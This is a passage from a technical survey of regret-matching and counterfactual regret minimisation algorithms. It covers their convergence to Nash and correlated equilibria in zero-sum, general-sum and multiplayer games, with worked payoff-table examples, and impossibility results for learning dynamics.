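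To compute the average strategy, a program has to store it alongside the current one, which takes a lot of memory in a large game. If a neural network represents the strategy, averaging may not be possible. Poor strategies from early rounds also stay in the average for a long time.

Part of the instability comes from the division that turns regrets into probabilities. A change of 1 in a player's regrets hardly moves its strategy when the positive regrets sum to 1,000, but can reverse it when they sum to 0.01. Smoothed variants keep the sum from falling below 1. Smooth predictive RM+ does this while using the last payoffs as a forecast. Extragradient RM+ instead evaluates the game at a tentative pair of strategies and uses the payoffs found there for its real update. Cai and colleagues proved that the current strategies of both converge to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum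 matrix game. With occasional restarts, they also converge at a linear rate, meaning that a bound on exploitability shrinks by a constant factor each round. Unlike ordinary regret matching, both variants require someone to choose a step size.

Zhang and colleagues removed that drawback. They treat the length of the regret vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) as the inverse of a step size, because a long vector changes direction slowly. In predictive RM+ the length can shrink, which makes the strategies erratic. Their variant, IREG-PRM+, prevents this by subtracting one number from every action's forecast regret, chosen so that the forecast leaves the length unchanged. Like extragradient RM+, it evaluates the game twice a round.

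With IREG-PRM+, each player's total regret stays below a constant no matter how many rounds are played, so the exploitability of the average strategies falls as 1/T instead of 1/√T. Reducing exploitability tenfold then takes about ten times as many rounds, rather than a hundred times as many. But the constant depends on the game, and the proof covers CFR only in games with an equilibrium that reaches every decision point with positive probability. In tests on six small games, no algorithm was best in all of them.

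*Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) gives a more explicit constant. Its rule uses the last payoffs to multiply the weight of each action instead of adding them to its regret. With two players, 100 actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees a summed exploitability of 0.1 after about 18,000 rounds, compared with 40,000 for plain regret matching. Guaranteeing 0.01 takes about 180,000 rounds, compared with 4 million. However, the rule has a fixed step size, so it depends on the scale of the payoffs.

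#### Alternating updates

Alternation breaks the cancellation in the proof, because the payoffs in the two players' regrets come from different pairs of strategies, so P₁ + P₂ need not be 0. Researchers have repaired the proof for alternating RM+ but not for alternating predictive RM+, which has no general guarantee even for its average strategies (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026, *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*). The CFR version of alternating predictive RM+ is nevertheless the fastest known solver on most benchmark games, and Obscuro, the superhuman Fog of War chess program, uses it.

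Nguyen and colleagues found that halving the forecast is enough to prove convergence when the players take turns updating. The average strategies converge to equilibrium at a 1/T rate, and the current strategies approach a single equilibrium. In one game they constructed, the current strategies never get close to equilibrium if the players use the same rule but update simultaneously, so the order of updates alone determines whether the current strategies converge there.

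Three other papers from autumn 2026 extended the theory of IREG-PRM+. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (Sullins and Kash, 2026) keeps the 1/T rate with one evaluation of the game per round, under either update order. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) proves that the current strategies of the original two-evaluation version approach a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. Their follow-up, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026), gives explicit linear rates for the one-evaluation version if the run settles at a small enough effective step size. Li and Huang tested 240 random games, and this condition held in all 163 that had a unique mixed equilibrium of the type they could check.

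The table summarises what is proved for two-player zero-sum matrix games.

| Variant | Exploitability of the average | Current strategies |
|---|---|---|
| RM+, simultaneous or alternating | At most order 1/√T | Can fail to converge |
| Predictive RM+, simultaneous | At most order 1/√T | Can fail to converge |
| Predictive RM+, alternating | No general guarantee | No general guarantee, but fast in tests |
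| Smooth predictive RM+ | At most order 1/T | Converge |
| IREG-PRM+ | At most order 1/T | Converge |
| Half-prediction RM+, alternating | At most order 1/T | Converge |

### Payoffs that almost cancel

The derivation of the equation for g₁ + g₂ uses the zero-sum assumption only when it cancels the payoffs. If the payoffs do not cancel, g₁ + g₂ has an extra term, which is the players' average total payoff per round during the run minus the total payoff that their average strategies would give them. If the payoffs always sum to the same constant, this term is 0 and the result still holds. If they always sum to a value between −δ and δ, the term is at most 2δ, so the average strategies form a 2(ε + δ)-Nash equilibrium. Gibson proved this bound in 2013.

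The bound is useful in poker, where programmers sometimes train on "tilted" versions of the game, with payoffs altered to encourage aggressive play, and then use the resulting strategy in the real game. The program Polaris, which won a 2008 match against human professionals, had strategies trained this way. Gibson applied CFR to tilted versions of 2-1 Hold'em, a two-player game made of the first two betting rounds of Texas hold'em, with about 16 million decision points. One tilt paid the winner a bonus of 7%, 14% or 35%. The other used the same percentages to reduce the loser's loss when the hands were shown and the winner's gain when the loser had folded.

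Payoffs in this game span 8 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). For a tilt of 35%, the bound guarantees only that no player can gain more than about 5.6 big blinds a hand in the long run, which is almost no guarantee. The strategies came far closer to equilibrium than that. CFR clearly stopped short of an exact equilibrium only in the second tilt at 35%.

The bound is probably so loose because the excess reaches 2δ only if the total payoff is as high as possible during the run and as low as possible under the average strategies. With a winner's bonus, the total is never negative, which halves the worst case. The second tilt can push the total either way, and it is the one that visibly failed, though Gibson's experiment does not establish that it failed for this reason.

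### Networks of two-player games

Convergence to Nash equilibrium also holds in some games with more than two players. For example, three people might each make one hand sign for Rock, Paper or Scissors and score it against both of the others. This is a polymatrix game, in which each connected pair of players in a network plays a two-player game, and each player uses one action in all of its games and adds up the payoffs. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) defines the version in which every pair plays a zero-sum game. A broader definition, in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022), requires only that the payoffs of all players together sum to zero.

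The proof also works for zero-sum games with more than two players if each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each involve one opponent. The opponents' separate average strategies then determine what a fixed action would have earned on average. Because the payoffs sum to zero over all players, the players' largest gains from deviating from the average strategies add up to the sum of their average regrets. If each of n players has average regret at most ε, the average strategies therefore form an nε-Nash equilibrium. Three-player poker is not such a game, because who wins a pot can depend on all three hands at once.

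*Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) shows that the players' marginal strategies in a CCE also form a Nash equilibrium in games that move from state to state, if a single player controls the transition in each state.

Regret matching still converges to an equilibrium in polymatrix games, but a player may not have a unique equilibrium value. Suppose player 3 must give one coin to either player 1 or player 2, who have no choices to make. Each pair plays a zero-sum game. Player 3 loses one coin either way, so every choice is an equilibrium, and player 1 gets 1 in some equilibria and 0 in others. A search that stops at this position therefore has no single value to assign to player 1, even though regret matching would find an equilibrium.

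Some two-player games also behave like zero-sum games even though the players' total payoff varies. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* includes strategically zero-sum games, which give the players the same incentives as some zero-sum game. They are exactly the two-player games in which no correlating signal can improve on an equilibrium that uses every action. The friends choosing between a ballet and a lecture fall outside this class, because tossing a shared coin gives them both higher payoffs than the equilibrium in which they choose separately at random.

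A game is harmonic if each player can be given a fixed strategy and a positive weight such that, whatever everyone is playing, the weighted sum of the players' gains from switching alone to their fixed strategies is 0. Rock-paper-scissors is an example, with equal weights and the uniform strategy for both players. Switching to uniform earns a player 0 on average, so a winning player would lose as much by switching as the other player would gain.

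Zhang and colleagues proved that IREG-PRM+, which does not need the weights as input, keeps every player's total regret below a constant in harmonic games with any number of players. They also proved that within T rounds, the strategies of at least one round, rather than the average strategies, form an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of order 1/√T. The proof relies on how this variant moves from round to round, so it does not extend to plain regret matching.

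## What fails with shared interests or a third player

The proof for two-player zero-sum games rested on this equation for the players' combined gain from deviating from the average strategies:

g₁ + g₂ = r₁ + r₂ + (P₁ + P₂) − (u₁(x̄, ȳ) + u₂(x̄, ȳ)).

In any game, regret matching stops the average regrets r₁ and r₂ from staying much above zero. The other terms compare the players' total payoff during the run with the total from their average strategies, and they vanish in a zero-sum game. If the players can gain or lose together, the difference between the two totals can stay large however long the run lasts.

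### Two players who want the same thing

In the game below, both players receive the payoff shown. Player 1 picks the row and player 2 the column.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | −1 |
| **B** | −1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the players alternate between (A, a) and (B, b). They earn 1 in every round, the highest payoff in the game. Player 1 would have averaged 0 by always playing A or always playing B, and 0.5 by always playing C, so player 1's average regret is −0.5. Player 2 would have averaged 0 with either column, so player 2's average regret is −1.

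Player 1's average strategy is half A and half B, and player 2's is half a and half b. If the players use these strategies independently, they match only half the time and earn 0 on average. Player 1 could earn 0.5 by switching to C, so the average strategies are not a Nash equilibrium. The equation gives the same gain of 0.5 when we add the sum of the regrets (−1.5) to the sum of the payoffs during the run (2) and subtract the sum of the payoffs from the average strategies (0).

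Averaging each player's strategy separately discards the information that A was always played with a, and B with b. In a two-player zero-sum game this does no harm, because any payoff one player loses as a result goes to the other.

Regret matching doesn't produce this alternating run from a uniform start. Against a uniform opponent, player 1 gets an average payoff of 0.5 from C and 0 from A or B, while player 2's columns are tied. If the program computes exact average payoffs, player 1 moves to C in round 2 and stays there, and player 2 keeps mixing evenly. This is a Nash equilibrium, although the players get only half of what they could. The alternating run still has low regret, so a proof of convergence to Nash equilibrium in games like this one can't rely on low regret alone.

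### What low regret still guarantees

The result about coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs) still holds because it applies to the joint distribution of play, which records how often each combination of actions occurred, rather than to each player's strategy separately.

If someone picks one round of the run at random and tells each player which action it took in that round, a player who follows this advice expects to earn its average payoff from the run. A player who instead commits to action a in advance expects to earn what a would have averaged over the run. The player's average regret for a is the second amount minus the first. If no player's average regret exceeds ε, then no player can gain more than ε by committing in advance, so the joint distribution of actions over the run is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium (ε-CCE). If players mix within a round, that round contributes the product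 of their separate probabilities to the joint distribution. The argument works for any number of players and any payoffs.

Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2023) proved in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* that if all players use Hedge with extra weight on the latest round, their distance from a CCE after T rounds shrinks almost as fast as 1/T, instead of 1/√T. Play converges faster, but the guarantee is still only for a CCE.

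Gibson points out that a game-playing program has trouble using that target because it needs some way to coordinate the players. The program could pick a round from its own simulation and play its action from that round, but the other players don't know which round it picked and may not have run the same simulation.

Hartline notes that Nash equilibria are exactly the coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs) in which the players' actions are independent. If every player's strategy converges during a low-regret run, the joint distribution approaches independent play, so the strategies must converge to a Nash equilibrium. The average strategies can therefore fail to approach a Nash equilibrium only if the players' strategies keep changing.

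Players may do better when their strategies keep changing. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, tested optimistic gradient descent, another low-regret rule, on a two-player game with three actions each. The players' total payoff at its only Nash equilibrium is 0.58. After 1,000 rounds, the joint distribution of play gave them 0.48 and 0.50, a total of 0.98 out of a possible 1. Neither could have got more than 0.35 by committing to one action. If they had used their average strategies independently, their total would have been only about 0.56, based on the same run's numbers.

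### A third player

Requiring payoffs to sum to zero does not help once there are three players. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who makes no choices and receives minus the sum of the others' payoffs. Players 1 and 2 still face the same decisions as before. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used this device in 1944.

In the game above, the third player would receive −2 when A meets a or B meets b, 2 when A meets b or B meets a, and −1 when player 1 plays C. Players 1 and 2 can still alternate between (A, a) and (B, b) without regret, and player 1 can still gain 0.5 by deviating from the average strategies.

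The proof now fails at an earlier step, which requires a fixed action's average payoff over the run to equal its payoff against the opponents' average strategies. Player 3's only action earns −2 in every round of the alternating run, but 0 against the average strategies of players 1 and 2. The two payoffs differ because player 3's payoff depends on whether the other two players' actions match, and their separate averages don't contain that information. This problem doesn't arise in the zero-sum polymatrix games described earlier.

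The construction also means that a method for finding Nash equilibria in every three-player zero-sum game would find them in every two-player game, and no fast method for doing that is known.

### How weak a CCE can be

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the other players do. A sensible player never uses one, but a CCE can include one. Gibson's example is a game in which player 2 always gets 0 and player 1 gets the following payoffs.

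| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | −1 | 1 |

B earns 1 more than C against either column, so C is strictly dominated. Consider a signal that recommends (A, a) half the time, (B, b) a quarter of the time and (C, b) a quarter of the time. Player 1 earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 by following it. Committing in advance to A earns 0.5, to B earns 1 and to C earns 0. The signal is therefore a CCE, even though it recommends C to player 1 a quarter of the time. Player 1 still does better by following it because it reveals when player 2 will play a, and a player who commits in advance gives up that information.

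A CCE can even recommend only strictly dominated actions. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, start from a coordination game with actions A and B and add a copy of each, A⁻ and B⁻, that works the same way but whose payoff is ε lower. Suppose that matching is worth 1 and mismatching 0. If a signal sends both players to A⁻ half the time and to B⁻ half the time, each gets 1 − ε. A player who instead commits to A or B gets 1/2, because the other player's action matches only half the time. So the signal is a CCE whenever ε is at most 1/2.

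They also give an identical-interest game with only one reasonable outcome, meaning that repeatedly deleting dominated actions leaves each player one action. The uniform distribution over three of the game's outcomes is still a CCE.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, found the same weakness in congestion games, where a player's cost depends on how many others use the same resources. Suppose two drivers each choose between two roads, and a road costs a driver 1 if used alone and 2 if shared. Each driver can also pay a toll of 0.4 that has no benefit. If a signal always sends them to different roads, assigned at random, and tells both to pay the toll, each driver's cost is 1.4. A driver who ignores the signal and commits to one road without the toll shares it half the time, for an average cost of 1.5. Both drivers therefore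 prefer to follow the signal, although the action it recommends is strictly dominated in every round.

Piliouras and colleagues also constructed low-regret learning rules that lead to this result. Each driver follows a fixed schedule of roads and tolls until the observed costs differ from a stored list, then switches permanently to a standard low-regret rule. This keeps regret low against any opponent, but two drivers using such rules pay the toll forever. A rule's regret guarantee alone therefore does not rule out absurd play.

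### Dominated actions under regret matching

Regret matching does better than its regret bound guarantees. Gibson proved that it eventually stops playing strictly dominated actions. In the toll example, paying the toll is always 0.4 worse than using the same road without it, so after T rounds the total regret for the toll version is 0.4T below the total for the free version. The √(mT) bound, scaled for four actions and costs that span a range of 1.4, keeps every total at or below 2.8√T. The toll version's total is therefore at most 2.8√T − 0.4T, which is negative once T exceeds 49. Regret matching gives no probability to an action with negative regret as long as some other action's regret is positive, so the drivers stop paying the toll.

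When no action has a positive regret total, Gibson's theorem requires the player to choose only actions with the highest total. A program that instead chooses uniformly at random, as Gray and colleagues' does, can still play a dominated action in those rounds.

The theorem also covers iterated dominance. Once the players stop using their dominated actions, other actions may become dominated in the smaller game that remains. The early rounds add only a fixed amount to the totals, and a newly dominated action falls further behind in every later round, so its regret also turns negative. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that if this process leaves one action for each player in a two-player game, the average strategies converge to the resulting equilibrium. In their three-outcome example, regret matching therefore finds the reasonable outcome, even though low regret alone would allow the others.

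Gibson's theorem applies to the strategies in each round, but their average can still be dominated. In the first game in this section, A and B are not dominated, but an even mixture of them earns 0 against either column, while C earns 0.5. Regret matching will eventually stop giving A and B positive probability in the same round, but it could still play A in some rounds and B in others so that the average is the dominated mixture. Gibson gives a similar example in which neither player has any regret but player 1's average strategy is strictly dominated.

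#### Sequential games

For games with a series of decisions, Gibson calls an action at a decision point dominated if it is worse than some alternative from there on, whatever the opponents do, provided they reach that point with positive probability. In Kuhn poker, player 2 should never call a bet with the Jack, which always loses, or fold the King, which always wins. Once player 2 avoids both mistakes, betting with the Queen becomes dominated for player 1. Player 2 will now fold a Jack and call with a King, so player 1 does better to check and then call a bet two-thirds of the time.

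CFR drops such actions under two conditions:

- The opponents must keep reaching the relevant decision points. For some fixed positive probability, they must reach each point with at least that probability in a fixed share of the rounds. CFR weights regrets by this probability, so a player learns nothing at a point that the opponents never reach.
- Rounds in which some decision point has no positive regret must become a vanishing share of the run. Gibson could not prove that this always happens, but found that the share fell over time in experiments.

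When both conditions hold, the dominated action's regret becomes negative after finitely many rounds, and the share of rounds in which CFR plays it goes to zero. The action also disappears from the average strategy, unless the player stops reaching that decision point. The second condition alone gives a similar result for strategies that are dominated in the whole game.

These theorems give the first theoretical reason to expect sensible play from CFR outside two-player zero-sum games. It is unclear how useful they are in practice, because a game may have few dominated actions. Three-player Texas hold'em is too complex to identify dominated actions beyond obvious errors such as folding the best possible hand, and Gibson leaves open how much of CFR's success there is explained by dominance.

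### Play that never settles

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that learning can cycle forever in a small game. In Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's version, the winner of a round earns 1 and the other player earns 0. If both choose the same action, nobody wins and both earn 0. The table shows who wins, with player 1 choosing the row.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | nobody | player 1 | player 2 |
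| **B** | player 2 | nobody | player 1 |
| **C** | player 1 | player 2 | nobody |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random, which gives each an expected payoff of 1/3. Suppose instead that play starts at (A, B), where player 1 wins. Player 2 would rather play C, which moves play to (A, C). If the players keep taking turns switching to the action they prefer, play moves through (B, C), (B, A), (C, A) and (C, B), then returns to (A, B). This cycle includes all six cells in which a player wins.

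Shapley analysed fictitious play, in which each player always picks the best response to the opponent's average play so far. A player switches action only when recent rounds outweigh all earlier ones, which takes longer as the history grows. In the long run, each stay in a cell lasts about 1.47 times as long as the previous one, so each full circuit takes almost ten times as long as the last, and the average strategies never stop moving.

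When player 2 is about to switch from B to C, player 1 has played A, B and C about 41%, 19% and 41% of the time, and player 2 has played them 28%, 59% and 13% of the time. Player 1 has earned an average of 0.59 and would have earned the same by always playing A, so player 1 has no regret. If both players used their average strategies independently, player 1 would earn 0.38 and could gain about 0.22 by switching to A.

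Viossat and Zapechelnyuk proved that regret matching is closely related to fictitious play. If a player's largest average regret is ε, every action with positive regret is within ε of a best response to the opponent's average play. Regret matching picks only such actions, except in rounds where no regret is positive, and ε shrinks towards zero, so in the long run it behaves like fictitious play with smaller and smaller errors.

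One theorem covers two-player games in which both players use rules from a broad family that includes regret matching, draw their actions at random, and play a fixed action whenever no regret is positive. In Shapley's game, the average strategies under any of these rules approach either the equilibrium or the cycle that fictitious play follows, but the theorem doesn't determine which. With uniform starting strategies and exact average payoffs, regret matching starts at the equilibrium and stays there because every regret is 0.

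The symmetry of Shapley's game can also make averaging look more reliable than it is. If play spends equal time in each of the six cells, both average strategies are uniform, which happens to be the equilibrium. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (2025) broke the symmetry by changing the payoff of one outcome, which made the equilibrium non-uniform. None of the existing regret-minimising algorithms it tested reliably found the new equilibrium.

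*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes Jordan's similar three-player game, in which fictitious play also follows a six-step cycle. Each player chooses Heads or Tails. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. In each of the cycle's six outcomes, exactly one player is dissatisfied and switches, which makes another player dissatisfied.

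Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's result extends to Jordan's game because each payoff depends on one opponent at a time. They left open whether it holds for games with three or more players in general, where each player responds to the joint record of the others' play rather than to their separate averages. The mathematics connecting the two rules does not cover that case.

### Positions without a single value

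Outside two-player zero-sum games, a position can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so a search has no single value to store for it.

Suppose player 1 can either stay at home, for a payoff of 8, or go out and play the friends' game described at the start. To choose the first move, a search needs a value for that game, but its three equilibria give player 1 different payoffs: 10 (both at the ballet), 7 (both at the lecture) and about 4.1 (separate random choices). Going out is better than staying at home only under the first equilibrium.

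If regret matching solves the friends' game, the answer depends on the order in which it updates the players:

- Suppose player 1 updates first from a uniform start. Player 1 chooses the ballet, which earns 5 on average against 3.5 for the lecture. Player 2 responds by also choosing the ballet, and both stay there. The stored value for player 1 is 10, and the search recommends going out.
- If player 2 updates first, the same reasoning takes both friends to the lecture. The stored value is 7, and the search recommends staying at home.
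- If both update together, player 1 moves to the ballet while player 2 moves to the lecture. Their strategies remain mirror images of each other, and each friend ends up with an average of between 4.1 and 4.25. The search again recommends staying at home.

Regret goes to zero in all three cases, so the regret bound gives no reason to prefer one value over another. The set of CCEs doesn't either, because a mixture of two CCEs is also a CCE, so every number from 4.1 to 10 is player 1's payoff in some CCE of the friends' game.

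The error bound for zero-sum search also fails. In a game with several equilibria, a tiny change in the payoffs can make the solver reach a different equilibrium, which can change the stored value by several points. The search then carries that change back to earlier positions.

Nash Q-learning, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman introduced in 1998, ran into this difficulty. It learns the value of each joint action in each state and updates its estimates using the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium in the next state. Hu and Wellman's proof that it converges requires every payoff table met during learning to have an equilibrium that either gives all players their highest payoff in the table or leaves no player worse off when others deviate. All the learners must also consistently select that kind of equilibrium. The friends' game has no equilibrium of either kind.

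A program can avoid the ambiguity by storing the value of a particular policy instead of the value of an equilibrium. If it plays its blueprint forward for every player, each player has a single well-defined average result. That average applies if everyone follows the blueprint from there on, but the real players may not.

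## Can a stronger learning rule or a merged team restore the guarantee?

Outside two-player zero-sum games, players with low regret may have correlated actions, and averaging each player's strategy separately discards the correlation. Researchers have tried to address this problem by using a stricter measure of regret, by using other learning rules and, in games between two teams, by treating each team as a single player.

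### A stricter kind of regret

External regret compares what a player earned over a run with what it would have earned by always playing one fixed action. Swap regret is the sum, over every action j, of how much more the player would have earned by playing the best alternative in the rounds when it played j.

The two can differ a lot, as in this example from Hartline's review, with player 1 choosing the row.

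| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose player 2 uses regret matching, while player 1 plays Up for 1,000 rounds and then Down for 1,000. Player 2 soon settles on Left. After the switch, Left loses 1 a round, but player 2 keeps playing it for about 100 rounds, until its total falls behind Right's. Player 2 then plays Right rather than Middle for the remaining 900 or so, because Middle did so badly in the first half that its total is still behind.

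Player 2 earns about 0 over the whole run, and no fixed action would have earned more than 0, so its external regret is almost zero. But Middle would have earned 1 in each of the 900 rounds when player 2 chose Right, so its swap regret is about 0.45 a round. Player 1 averages about 0.9 a round, although no fixed mixture of Up and Down can earn more than 0 against a player who best-responds to it. Hartline shows that an opponent cannot gain a lasting advantage of this kind over a player whose swap regret goes to zero.

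The original regret matching procedure targets this finer kind of regret. For each pair of actions j and k, the player tracks how much more it would have earned per round, on average, had it played k whenever it played j. If its last action was j, it switches to k with probability equal to that gain (if positive) divided by a fixed constant, and repeats j with the remaining probability. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player does this, the joint distribution of play converges with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria (CEs).

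The two colleagues get 2 each for meeting at the café and 1 each for meeting at the station. In the first round, player 1 goes to the café and player 2 to the station. Player 1 would have gained 1 by switching, and player 2 would have gained 2. If the constant is 5, they switch with probabilities 1/5 and 2/5. With probability 8/25 only player 2 switches, and they meet at the café from then on. With probability 3/25 only player 1 switches, and they meet at the station. Player 2 still has some regret about the café and switches to it with probability 1/10. If player 2 stays, neither has any regret after the next round, and they keep meeting at the station.

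The chance of staying put matters because, if both players always switched when another action looked better, they would swap places every round and never meet.

This guarantee holds only if every player follows the procedure. Hart and Mas-Colell also give a version that works whatever the other players do. In that version, the player solves a small system of equations each round to find its probabilities. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour later found a general method, which Hartline describes. The player runs one copy of any low-regret rule for each of its actions, and each copy learns what to play in place of that action. With 20 actions, a player using regret matching would run 20 copies, each keeping 20 regret totals.

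Low swap regret rules out dominated recommendations. In the road game, switching from a road with the toll to the same road without it gains 0.4 every time, so if a driver's swap regret goes to zero, the share of rounds in which the driver pays the toll must go to zero too. Regret matching also drops the toll, but proving this requires Gibson's separate theorem on dominated actions.

Low swap regret does not make the average strategies a Nash equilibrium. In the earlier game, two players alternate between (A, a) and (B, b), and player 1 could also choose the safe action C. Whenever player 1 plays A, player 2 plays a, and A is the best reply. The same is true of B and b. Neither player has any swap regret, and the run is an exact CE, yet player 1 can gain 0.5 by deviating from the average strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell did not expect their procedure to reach Nash equilibria, because all players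 observe the same history, which coordinates their play.

A program that searches before a move still has no way to coordinate with the real players. The correlated equilibrium may also be a bad one, as in the example of the colleagues stuck at the station.

Swap regret is also harder to keep low when there are many actions. The improved bound that Hartline gives for the general recipe's average swap regret grows with the square root of the number of actions. Newer algorithms depend much less on that number, but *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) points out that the number of rounds they need grows exponentially as the target regret shrinks.

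### Looking for a rule that reaches Nash equilibrium

Some other learning rule might still reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. But finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which is one reason to doubt that any rule can do so quickly.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In the standard version, an enormous graph consists of separate paths and loops. The solver is given one end of a path and must find another end, but can look up the neighbours of only one node at a time. Following the path always works, but it can take exponentially many steps.

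In two-player zero-sum games, regret matching reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium within 4m/ε² rounds when payoffs span a range of 1. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed that no algorithm can find an ε-Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in time polynomial in the game's size and 1/ε, unless every PPAD problem has a fast algorithm. A learning rule with rounds that take little computation and a bound like regret matching's for all two-player games would therefore give every PPAD problem a fast algorithm.

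The hardness result concerns the worst case as games grow. A program can still solve a small payoff table exactly, and a learning rule may still do well in the particular games people care about. The result also doesn't exclude a rule that always converges but sometimes takes exponentially long. Two other theorems address whether a rule can converge at all, however long it takes.

#### Players who know only their own payoffs

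A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs, though they may depend on the others' strategies and the player's own payoffs. Regret matching and all its variants described so far are uncoupled.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, consider processes in which strategies move continuously through time. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

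- Each player's direction and speed depend smoothly on everyone's current strategies, and on nothing else from the past.
- Every game in the family has exactly one Nash equilibrium, so the players never have to choose between equilibria.
- The process must reach that equilibrium from every starting point, and small displacements from it must die out at an exponential rate.

They exhibit games such that no uncoupled process meets these conditions for all the games in any neighbourhood of them, however small.

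One of their examples is Jordan's three-player game with one player's actions relabelled. Each player has two actions and earns 1 for differing from the next player, with player 3 followed by player 1. At the only equilibrium, everyone plays each action with probability 1/2. If one of player 3's two winning payoffs rises from 1 to 1.1, player 1 must play one action with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52, to keep player 3 indifferent, while the others still mix evenly. A process that converges in this new game must stay at the new equilibrium once it is there.

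Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games. Since the process is uncoupled, player 1 must also stand still at (0.52, 0.5, 0.5) in the original game, where that point is not an equilibrium. The same argument works for every small shift, so a player who has drifted from 0.5 while the others are at 0.5 never corrects the drift. The three players' rates of self-correction therefore add up to zero. This is a contradiction, because they must add up to a negative number for all small displacements to die out.

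The theorem does not rule out convergence in special families of games. In two-player zero-sum games, for example, a player who knows its own payoffs also knows the opponent's, and uncoupled rules can converge.

#### Players who know everything

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement that the rule be uncoupled, so players can know the whole game. The process can run in continuous time or in rounds, but it must be deterministic and continuous, its next position must depend only on the current strategies, and it must stay put at every Nash equilibrium. Convergence means that some continuous function of the strategies falls strictly along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

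They proved that no such process exists for this game:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Centre** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

(Top, Left) and (Top, Right) are equilibria, and so is every pair in which player 1 plays Top and player 2 mixes Left and Right. Another line of equilibria leads from (Top, Right) to (Centre, Right), and so on through six corners back to (Top, Left), forming a closed loop. The space of all strategy pairs has no holes, so any loop in it can shrink to a point. If every path ran downhill to the equilibria, the process would squeeze the whole space into a thin band around the loop without tearing it. This is impossible because the band has a hole that the original space lacks.

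Games with such a loop are rare, and a tiny random change to the payoffs usually destroys it. For every game without this kind of degeneracy, Milionis and colleagues give a process that converges by computing an equilibrium in advance and heading straight for it. This moves the difficulty into computing the equilibrium. They also found a non-negligible family of games in which no process converges even to approximate equilibria, but they had to assume that the process stops at every approximate equilibrium.

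#### Memory and randomness

Neither theorem applies directly to regret matching. Its next strategy depends on regret totals from the whole run, so two runs with the same current strategies can have different next strategies. When actions are sampled, the update is also random.

Extra memory helps. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, let each player keep additional internal quantities, such as forecasts of its payoffs. If a game has an isolated equilibrium in which every player uses every action, and the equilibrium meets a mild regularity condition, some uncoupled rule of this kind converges to it from nearby starting points. But they also construct pairs of games for which no rule can settle at the mixed equilibria of both, so the designer needs to know something about the game before choosing the rule.

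Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that if a game has a pure equilibrium, players who remember the last two rounds and experiment at random can reach one with probability one. For example, each player can repeat its action if nobody changed actions in the last two rounds and its own action is a best response, and otherwise choose at random. Once the players happen to play the same pure equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there. This is close to exhaustive search, and it can take far too long in a game with many players and actions.

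### Faster convergence to coarse correlated equilibrium

Most recent work keeps coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) as the target and focuses on reaching it faster. If all players use the same rule, their strategies change gradually, so a rule that predicts the next round from past ones can guarantee much less regret than regret matching. The table gives bounds on each player's total regret in a game with n players and at most m actions each, omitting constant factors.

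| Rule or analysis | Total regret per player |
|---|---|
| Regret matching, any opponents | √(mT) |
| Optimistic Hedge, 2021 analysis | n log m log⁴ T |
| Cautious Optimism, 2025 | n log² m log T |
| Higher-order optimism, 2026 | n³ log² m |
| Multiplicative optimism, 2026 | √n log m |
| Cautiously adaptive Optimistic Hedge, 2026 | √n log m |

Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025), in *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism*, slow a player's learning when its regret becomes very negative, even though that player is doing better than any fixed action would have. They do this because the distance from a CCE depends on the player with the most regret, and in a bound on the sum of regrets, one player's very negative regret can offset another's large positive regret.

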